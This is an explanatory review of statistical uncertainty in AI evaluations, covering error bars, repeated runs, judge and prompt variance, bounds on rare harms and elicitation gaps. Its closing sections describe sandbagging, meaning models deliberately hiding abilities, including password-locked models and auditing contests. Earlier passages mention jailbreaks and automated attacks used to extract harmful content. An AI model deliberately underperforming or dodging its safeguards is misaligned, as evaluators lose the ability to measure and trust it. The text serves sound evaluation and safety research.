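With 100 tasks that split as GPT-5's did, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run per task, 4.2 for six and 4.1 for an unlimited number. Repeated runs help more in Miller's example, where the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ runs per item, the variance is then $(1+2/K)/3$ of its single-run value. Two runs per item cut it by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of items halves the variance in both cases.

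Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs can narrow a confidence interval. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little randomness to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. They used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and repetition would probably have helped more at a higher temperature. They estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile once writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 model attempts. A safety task that takes an expert days to build may well exceed that threshold, although a long agent run is expensive too.

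Pooling all the runs as if they were independent can give the wrong standard error. In the pass@10 example, both models score 20%. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks make 1,000 runs, so the pooled standard error is 1.3 points for both. That is correct for the erratic model, which has a 20% chance on every attempt at any task. The other model always solves the same 20 tasks, so the extra nine runs per task add no information. The standard error of its score is 4 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks, and zero as an estimate of performance on these 100. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

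Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of run-to-run randomness, even though it may look like a way to save compute. On a true/false test whose items have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the normal temperature, the variance is 1/12 between items and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always solves half the items and never solves the other half. The within-items variance disappears, but the between-items variance rises to 1/4. The error bar from a single run is no narrower than before, and repeated runs can no longer narrow it. If the success rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 at the normal temperature, going to temperature zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

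### Which terms belong in the error bar

Whether the between-items term belongs depends on the estimand. For what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, a different draw of items is beside the point, so only the within-items term counts. For generalized accuracy, both terms count. For 100 tasks with the GPT-5 split, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Estimand | 1 run per task | 6 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
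|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (these tasks) | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy (tasks like these) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The same 600 runs thus support an error bar of ±2.3 points or ±8.3 points, each correct for a different question.

NIST's researchers compared methods for estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on 22 models and three benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, describes the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The usual formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times and separating the two sources of variance narrowed both. A generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. This gain depends on extra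 assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

The regression also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. This makes "tasks like these" harder to define, because an evaluator who writes a second set of tasks to match the first in difficulty for humans may not have matched it in difficulty for models.

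An evaluator needs at least two runs per item to compute the benchmark-accuracy interval, because with only one run they cannot tell whether a success was reliable or lucky. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a usable estimate of the between-items and within-items variance. The variance of the per-item averages overstates the true between-items variance, because averages over a few runs differ partly by luck. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract the within-items variance divided by *K*, the number of runs per item.

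For a safety decision, generalized accuracy is nearly always the better choice, because attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, allows exceptions when the particular items matter in themselves, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a set of important open problems. A test of whether a model can carry out one specific dangerous procedure might be another exception.

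### Comparisons between two models

Wang measured the two components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. (Wang calls the within-items component prediction noise and the between-items component data noise.) Prediction noise was usually the larger of the two, which seems to contradict both the GPT-5 split and the results of Zhou and colleagues. The explanation is that Wang measured noise in paired comparisons, where two models attempt the same items and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other item by item:

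$$\operatorname{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \operatorname{Var}(p_{A,i} - p_{B,i}) + \mathbb{E}[p_{A,i}(1-p_{A,i})] + \mathbb{E}[p_{B,i}(1-p_{B,i})]$$

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same items cancels much of the variation in difficulty, because an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The run-to-run randomness of the two models is independent, so its variances add. If a second agent had exactly the same success rate as GPT-5 on each of METR's tasks, the variation in difficulty would cancel completely, and all the noise in the comparison would come from randomness within tasks, even though that randomness accounts for only a third of the variance in either agent's own score.

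Repeated runs therefore help much more in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two versions of a software agent trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores the pairing and uses one run per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

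The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data came only from tests whose questions have correct answers, and the analysis did not adjust for grouped items, so the pattern may not hold for tests of deception or refusal.

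A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on the market should run both on the same tasks, several times each. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task can remove some of the variation between tasks from the standard error. A developer who compares one model's score with a fixed threshold can't do this, so all of that variation remains, and the main way to reduce the standard error is to add more tasks.

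### Small tests

The central limit theorem applies to large samples, but many safety tests are small because each task takes so much work to build. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

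The formula is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. If a model succeeds on two of ten tasks, the interval extends below 0%.

For independent items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success rate *r* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *r*, where the standard error is computed from *r* rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the updated belief about the success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

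| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 of 100 | 12% to 28% | 13% to 29% |

Grouped items in small tests are harder to handle. In the simulations, neither the usual interval nor Miller's clustered version reached its stated coverage. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached its stated coverage, and it had an advantage because its assumptions matched the process that generated the simulated data.

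Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, so the disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is about how many are enough. They decline to name a number, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large tests. This seems right, but for a score of 20% on 100 questions, switching to an alternative moves each end of the interval by only about one percentage point. Accounting for related questions that are grouped together could change the interval far more.

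### No harmful outcomes in *n* trials

Evaluators who test for rare behaviour often see none at all. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and advised using it when *n* is above 30. If 300 trials produce no harmful outcomes, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the exact numbers of clean trials needed to put the bound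 below 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

These bounds are weak for widely used systems, because a rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 10,000 harmful outcomes in a million uses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should shift the odds between two possible rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, a clean record favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not shift the odds by a factor of two.

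The 300 trials must also be independent draws from the conditions that matter. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts are 300 runs, but if the model responds to each prompt the same way every time, they bound the rate across prompts no more tightly than about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide to summarising evidence on harms, recommends asking two things when a trial reports no adverse effects: how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The 3/*n* rule accounts for the number of patients but not for the thoroughness of the search.

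### What the formulas assume

Every formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the items were drawn at random from the population of interest, but evaluators usually write the tasks they can think of or collect those that are available. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent public problems from a programming website, and they describe the wider population their intervals refer to as an idealisation. The formulas also assume that runs of the same item are independent, that conditions stay fixed from run to run and that the grading is correct. Evaluators who use only one prompt and one judge cannot estimate how much the score would vary with others.

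The formulas have no term for elicitation or for behaviour in deployment. Each $p_i$ is the success rate of one model in one harness, with one set of instructions and one limit on effort. Kaur says that harm rates also depend on how the behaviour is elicited and scored, as well as on the model, and therefore treats sample size as one of three conditions for a sound conclusion. The other two are that the test inputs represent those the model will meet in use, and that good behaviour on them carries over to inputs outside the test. Running more trials of the same kind does not meet either of these two conditions.

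If the developer expanded the 100-task test to 10,000 independent tasks and the score stayed at 20%, the interval would shrink to 19.2–20.8%, even further from the 35% that a more skilful user might get.

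## Variation from prompts, judges and test set-ups

Before running the 100-task test, the evaluator has to word the instructions, choose a harness and decide how to grade the results. The grader is now often another language model, called a judge or autograder. Different but reasonable choices might have produced a score of 17 or 26 instead of 20.

Uncertainty about the choice of prompt, judge or test set-up falls between chance and deep ignorance. With a single judge, the uncertainty is systematic. An evaluator who tries several judges can measure how much they differ and average out some of the difference, as with test items.

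### Variance components

Educational researchers met this problem in exams. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, but also on the question, the teacher who marks it and perhaps the day. Older test theory combined all the errors into a single term. In 1963 Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser introduced generalizability theory, which separately estimates the error from each source, called a facet.

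The method starts with a small pilot that crosses the facets, so that every judge grades every item under every prompt wording. The evaluator then fits a mixed model, a regression that treats each score as an overall average plus adjustments for the item, the judge, the prompt and their combinations, plus leftover noise. The fit gives a variance component for each of these. To project the error of a new design, the evaluator divides each component by the number of levels the design would average over, and adds up the results. With only items and judges, the formula is

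$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}$$

for *N* items and *M* judges. The second term doesn't contain *N*, so adding items can't shrink it.

Suppose single scores on the 100-task test have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as they do at a 20% success rate, and different judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The last column below shows how often the usual 95% interval would contain the average over all possible judges if evaluators picked judges at random.

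| Items | Judges | Usual standard error | Standard error with the judge term | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 78% |
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 12% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 91% |

With one judge, adding more tasks narrows the interval around that judge's verdict, but that verdict may not be close to the average across judges. Using five judges on the original 100 tasks gives a smaller error than using one judge on 10,000.

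A full analysis also includes interactions. The item-by-judge component, for example, measures how much judges disagree about particular items after allowing for each judge's overall strictness. The evaluator divides this component by *N* times *M*, so adding either items or judges reduces its contribution.

### Judge disagreement in a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to language models under the name "total evaluation error". Its safety application used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether responses are unsafe in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, funded the work. Messing collected responses from four models to 36 prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items, each a prompt with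 one response. Three judge models graded the items under up to five wordings of the judging instructions, with up to eight repeats.

| Source | Share of the variance of the average score | Do more items reduce it? | Do more judges reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges overall | 43.8% | No | Yes |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% | Yes | No |
| Disagreement between judges about particular items | 16.7% | Yes | Yes |
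| Judges responding differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% | No | Yes |
| Everything else | About 6% | Varies | Varies |

By Messing's formula, using ten times as many items would cut the variances in the second and third rows to a tenth of their size but leave those in the first and fourth unchanged, so the standard error would fall by only about a fifth. The judges rated 94% of the responses safe, and the variance came mostly from the other 6%, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. No single judge was responsible for the judges' large share of the variance. The three judge-related rows made up 73% of it with the full panel, and between 68% and 83% after Messing removed any one judge.

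Messing then projected the standard error of 360 designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and all eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Without spending more, an evaluator could still cut it by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

In the safety application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars were roughly two to three times as wide. The first version of AILuminate used several evaluator models, so this result applies more to single-judge tests than to that benchmark's published grades.

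Messing also showed that coverage fell as the sample grew, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judges scored each match under five wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. With 100 matches, nominal 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. The corrected intervals still contained it at least 95% of the time. Averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

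### Judges in comparisons between models

A lenient judge matters more for a fixed threshold than for a comparison. If a judge wrongly passes an extra 5% of every model's attempts, a score of 28% becomes 33% and crosses the developer's 30% threshold, but the difference between two models stays the same. A judge distorts a comparison when it is more lenient towards one model than the other. Messing's analysis has no term for this system-by-judge interaction.

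Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it, and argues that studies like Messing's answer a question about the quality of the grading, because they take the item rather than the AI system as the thing to measure. Anand's main experiment had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5 on four sets of items. The outcome of interest was reliability, the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed

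$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}}$$

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges in the pool. Three of the nine were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already in the pool. With only the other six, the ceiling rose to 0.80 on MT-Bench and was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on which judges an evaluator considers eligible, and Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined unless it comes with a list of those judges.

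The way an evaluator asks for a judgment can matter even more. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to about 0.99, although this part covered only 11 systems. Comparing answers in pairs also introduced a new bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance out this bias by running every comparison in both orders.

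In Anand's experiment, a service between the researcher and the judges was storing responses, so at first 99.8% of the repeat judgments were exact copies of earlier ones. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent from run to run.

### Prompt wording and harnesses

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores depend on the way a question is written. They tested eight models on questions from eight benchmarks, which they altered by adding typos, stray characters or irrelevant context, or by paraphrasing. None of the changes affected the correct answers. For each kind of change, they recorded the worst drop in accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to typos and other changes to words but only 0.4 to paraphrasing, while the small model Llama 3.1-8B lost 21.6 points to stray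 characters around the question. Among the six models with public weights, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

They also split the variance in each model's answers into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Variance between versions made up roughly half of the total for most of the models with public weights, and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this part includes run-to-run randomness, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

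Messing got a very different result on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, where all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Much of the gap is probably because Romanou and colleagues measured variance in single answers, while Messing measured variance in the average score, which doesn't change when a new wording fixes one answer and spoils another.

The variance due to prompts also depends on which prompts the evaluator considers acceptable. Messing used four wordings, which gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and excluded a fifth that did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many responses to the fifth prompt ran on until the system cut them off, and scoring those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. There is a good case for excluding that prompt, because it partly tested whether the model could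 guess the answer format.

For agents, Messing counts a change of harness as a change of prompt. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, publishes error bars that reflect only reruns of those tasks. On its leaderboard, these error bars separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses and estimated that the model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The error bars separated none of the pairs once they included this interaction and the variation from task selection. Someone who will use the models in the leaderboard's harness can ignore the interaction, but not the variation from task selection.

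### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Pilot studies and agent tests often have little data for each judge, topic or task. Hierarchical Bayesian models help by using the results for one group to inform the estimates for others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of this kind, with free software, from the UK AI Security Institute.

Suppose that ten of the 100 tasks involve one type of software flaw, and the model solves five of them, compared with 20% overall. Taken alone, the group suggests a success rate of 50%. But ten tasks are few, and some of the excess is probably luck. A hierarchical model moves the estimate for the group towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest version,

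$$\hat{\theta}_g = w\,\bar{s}_g + (1-w)\,\bar{s}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}$$

where $\bar{s}_g$ is the group's score, $n_g$ is its number of tasks, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true success rates between groups, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of single scores within a group. If $\tau$ is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 40, the estimate is about 32%. With 100 tasks in the group and the same scores, it would be about 46%. A full Bayesian analysis also estimates $\tau$ from the data, starting from a prior, and widens the intervals to reflect doubt about it.

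In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval, and Luettgau and colleagues describe the plain average as an overestimate. That is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally, which is a choice of estimand that can't be settled statistically. With only two domains, the prior also strongly influences the estimate of how much domains vary in general.

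Another example used GAIA, an agent benchmark of 165 tasks, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, an AI model passed either every run or none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. Buran and Čadek likewise found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results on a mathematics contest and an agent benchmark varied more than a simple binomial model predicts, even when that model includes terms for each agent's ability and each task's difficulty.

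Bayesian methods can also give the probability that a success rate is above a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues argue that decisions need something like this, since it would be odd to treat a rate of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous because the threshold is 25%. For 20 successes on 100 independent tasks, the simple Bayesian method for small tests gives a probability of about 1.5% that the true rate exceeds 30%. Adding judge variation with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points raises that probability to roughly 7%.

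The 2026 study *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four ways of computing intervals: the usual formula, a bootstrap that resamples single items, the cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignore the grouping of the data and gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

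This helps when each run is expensive. But pooling and priors are designed to keep estimates stable when data are scarce, so stability alone doesn't show that the estimates are right.

### Random draws and fixed choices

An error bar that includes variation from judges or prompts usually treats them as random draws from a population. Generalizability theory calls a facet, such as judges or prompts, random if the evaluator would accept any other set of the same size in place of the one used, and fixed if those in the study are the only ones of interest. For example, *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats its two kinds of rater as a fixed facet because the researchers did not want to generalize to a third kind.

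The prompts that a company's future customers will write can reasonably be treated as a population, and the company can sample from it. It is harder to treat judges this way, because evaluators deliberately choose them from a modest number of models made by a few companies. Messing therefore treats judges as fixed and prompt wordings as random, but still includes variance for generalizing to new judges in the interval. This makes the interval too wide for readers interested only in the study's own panel of judges. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value for that panel 99% to 100% of the time.

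Even if judges were drawn at random, three would be too few to estimate reliably how much judges vary. For three draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. Judges also aren't independent. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge misses the same coded threat, they will agree perfectly, and the mistake can be detected only with human labels or items with known answers.

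Prompts that differ in kind are also hard to treat as a sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies, one of which asks the model to reason step by step, as a sample from a wider universe of common strategies. Messing advises against treating direct and step-by-step prompts this way, because switching between them may change what the test measures. Messing's advice seems better for safety tests, since a step-by-step prompt may reveal an ability that a direct prompt doesn't, and averaging the two scores would hide it.

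When a judge is consistently biased in one direction, the evaluator should correct the bias if possible instead of treating it as noise. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate such biases when analysing the evaluation results, by adding terms for the grader, the length of the answer, and whether the grader and the answer come from the same model. In the paper's simulated example, a human and an autograder score the same 100 answers, and the autograder is consistently harsher. The evaluator could then change the autograder's instructions, or keep them and allow for the harshness when interpreting the scores.

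If no correction is available, the evaluator can report a sensitivity range, which covers the scores under each reasonable choice. Suppose three judges grade the same 100 attempts and count 17, 20 and 26 successes. If the judges are treated as random draws, the average is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 32% from judge variation alone. The interval is wide mainly because there are only three judges. The sensitivity range is 17% to 26%, and each score needs its own error bar for the selection of tasks. The score is below the 30% line with all three judges, though the range doesn't predict the score a fourth would give.

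Publishing every configuration also makes it harder to choose a favorable one. Messing estimates that a developer who entered 27 versions of a model in a contest like Chatbot Arena and published only the best would gain about 56 rating points if the contest used a single judge and wording. The estimated gain falls to 32 points if the organizers average over three judges and five wordings. In a safety test, a developer might instead have an incentive to pick the set-up with the lowest score.

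## Uncertainty about how much capability was elicited

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with the best effort available to a relevant user. If a model succeeded in 20 out of 100 attempts in the test but could have succeeded in 35 with a more skilful user making that effort, the gap is 15 percentage points. The evaluator observes only the test score and has to estimate the gap.

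### An error that mostly points one way

Let $s$ be the measured score, $s^*$ the score that the best available effort would reach on average, $\varepsilon$ the sampling error, and $g$ the elicitation gap apart from that sampling error. Then

$$s = s^* - g + \varepsilon$$

An evaluator can elicit less capability than the best available methods would, but not more, so this gap can only lower the score. Sampling error is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Averaging over more runs reduces the sampling error but not the gap, because every run uses the same prompt, tools and limits.

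Uncertainty about elicitation affects the two ends of an error bar differently. In the 12% to 28% interval, the lower end still holds for attainable capability, because any user who copies the evaluator's set-up can expect at least 12%. The upper end applies only to that set-up, and a better one could score above 28%. A measured score is therefore closer to a lower bound on attainable capability than to a central estimate.

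Some errors, such as lenient grading, do push scores up. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 automated attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Sonnet 4. A judge model counted 40% of the attempts as successes, but a person who read those responses found nothing usable. The judge model had often given credit to well-organised refusals.

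Picking the highest-scoring of many prompts also inflates the score. Suppose 16 prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points from run-to-run randomness. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

### Prompts, refusals and harnesses

A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could do it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers test two versions of each model, one that never refuses and one with its safeguards in place. Scores from the safeguarded version alone give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The paper's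 review of company reports found that few covered both versions and that outside evaluators had mostly tested only the safeguarded one.

It can be hard to establish how much capability a jailbreak adds. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic believed the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure how much the prompt had added to the capability already available.

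Harnesses can affect scores far more than wording does. Riegler and colleagues cite a 2026 project, AgentFlow, in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. That range is much larger than the standard deviation of 3.5 points that Messing estimated for the model-by-harness interaction. Messing's figure excludes the part of a harness's effect that is the same for every model, which is what an attacker gains by switching to a better harness.

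Riegler and colleagues built a system for finding software flaws around a very small model with 1.2 billion parameters. The system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, which included a pattern detector and a library of prepared exploits, the same model found none that a crash test could confirm. Testing the model alone would miss what an attacker with those parts could do, but the full system's results would overstate the model's own ability because the other parts did some of the work.

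### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, and evaluators often limit it by capping the number of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' success rate on a set of narrow cyber tasks rose steadily as the cap increased. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

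According to AISI, many models in earlier tests soon stopped improving as the budget grew, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, the strongest models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cyber evaluations typically allow, and have solved some tasks that no model had solved before.

The gain from a larger budget varies a good deal between models and kinds of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took completed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and worked out which would still have succeeded under a limit of $0.80 per task. Removing the limit raised the success rate by 18.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 for DeepSeek v4 Flash, but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80. On a test of defensive security work, extra spending made no meaningful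 difference. An evaluator therefore can't add one model's gain to another model's score.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on examples of the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the millions or billions in a language model, can recover up to half of the performance gap the study measured.

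If a small change to a model brings out an ability, the ability must have been mostly there already, because so small a change presumably can't hold much new knowledge. *Bits That Count* uses this idea to separate elicitation from teaching. When a model already has an ability, a few bits of information from a single example can unlock much of its maximum performance, but teaching a new ability takes more information. Heavy fine-tuning may therefore change the estimand from what the model can do now to what it could learn.

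### Models that hide a known ability

A model may also underperform because of its own training, and researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Evaluators can't directly measure how much ability an unknown model is hiding. They can, however, train a model to hide an ability of known size and then see how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the key. The recovery rate is

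$$R = \frac{\text{score after elicitation} - \text{score while hiding}}{\text{score with the key} - \text{score while hiding}}$$

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual design, in which models are trained to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many were used.

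In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned the design into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a blue team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 person-hours, during which it was also allowed to train the models, it had classified two correctly.

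Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full hidden ability of both models on the tasks where they had underperformed. The blue team didn't have time to try this on the one set of tasks where the second model underperformed, so the result for that model came only after the contest. Training that model on other tasks did not help.

The same training also raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing, in two cases by 10 points. For the second hiding model, it added about 35 points while the password added only 13, a recovery rate well over 200%. Some of these gains probably reflect ordinary under-elicitation or new learning. Some may come from selection, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

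In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded how models' internal activity differed between honest and underperforming answers, then set that activity to the honest value at a few chosen layers.

| Models | Method | Hidden ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues: tasks with long answers | Fine-tuning on one demonstration | Often most of it |
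| Greenblatt and colleagues: multiple-choice questions | Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples | Most of it |
| Taylor and colleagues: two hiding models | Prompting | Unreliable |
| Taylor and colleagues: two hiding models | Training not to refuse | None |
| Taylor and colleagues: two hiding models | Fine-tuning on one demonstration of the same task | All of it |
| Le and colleagues: 11 password-locked models | Editing internal activity | 94% to 101% |
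| Le and colleagues: a Gemma model from an earlier benchmark | Editing internal activity | 44% |
| Le and colleagues: a model with a lock built into its internal processing | Editing internal activity | None |

The 94% to 101% relies on honest activity that Le and colleagues took from runs of those 11 models with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who had the password could simply use it. That study instead writes the opening of the model's answer, which partly recovers the ability, and uses the resulting activity as a stand-in for honest activity.

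These experiments serve as positive controls, like a sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory runs through its test. Kaur argues that a negative result means little without one. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a procedure produces a dangerous result from a model that has the ability, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from a model that lacks it. A negative result then shifts the odds towards "lacks it" by a factor of

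$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

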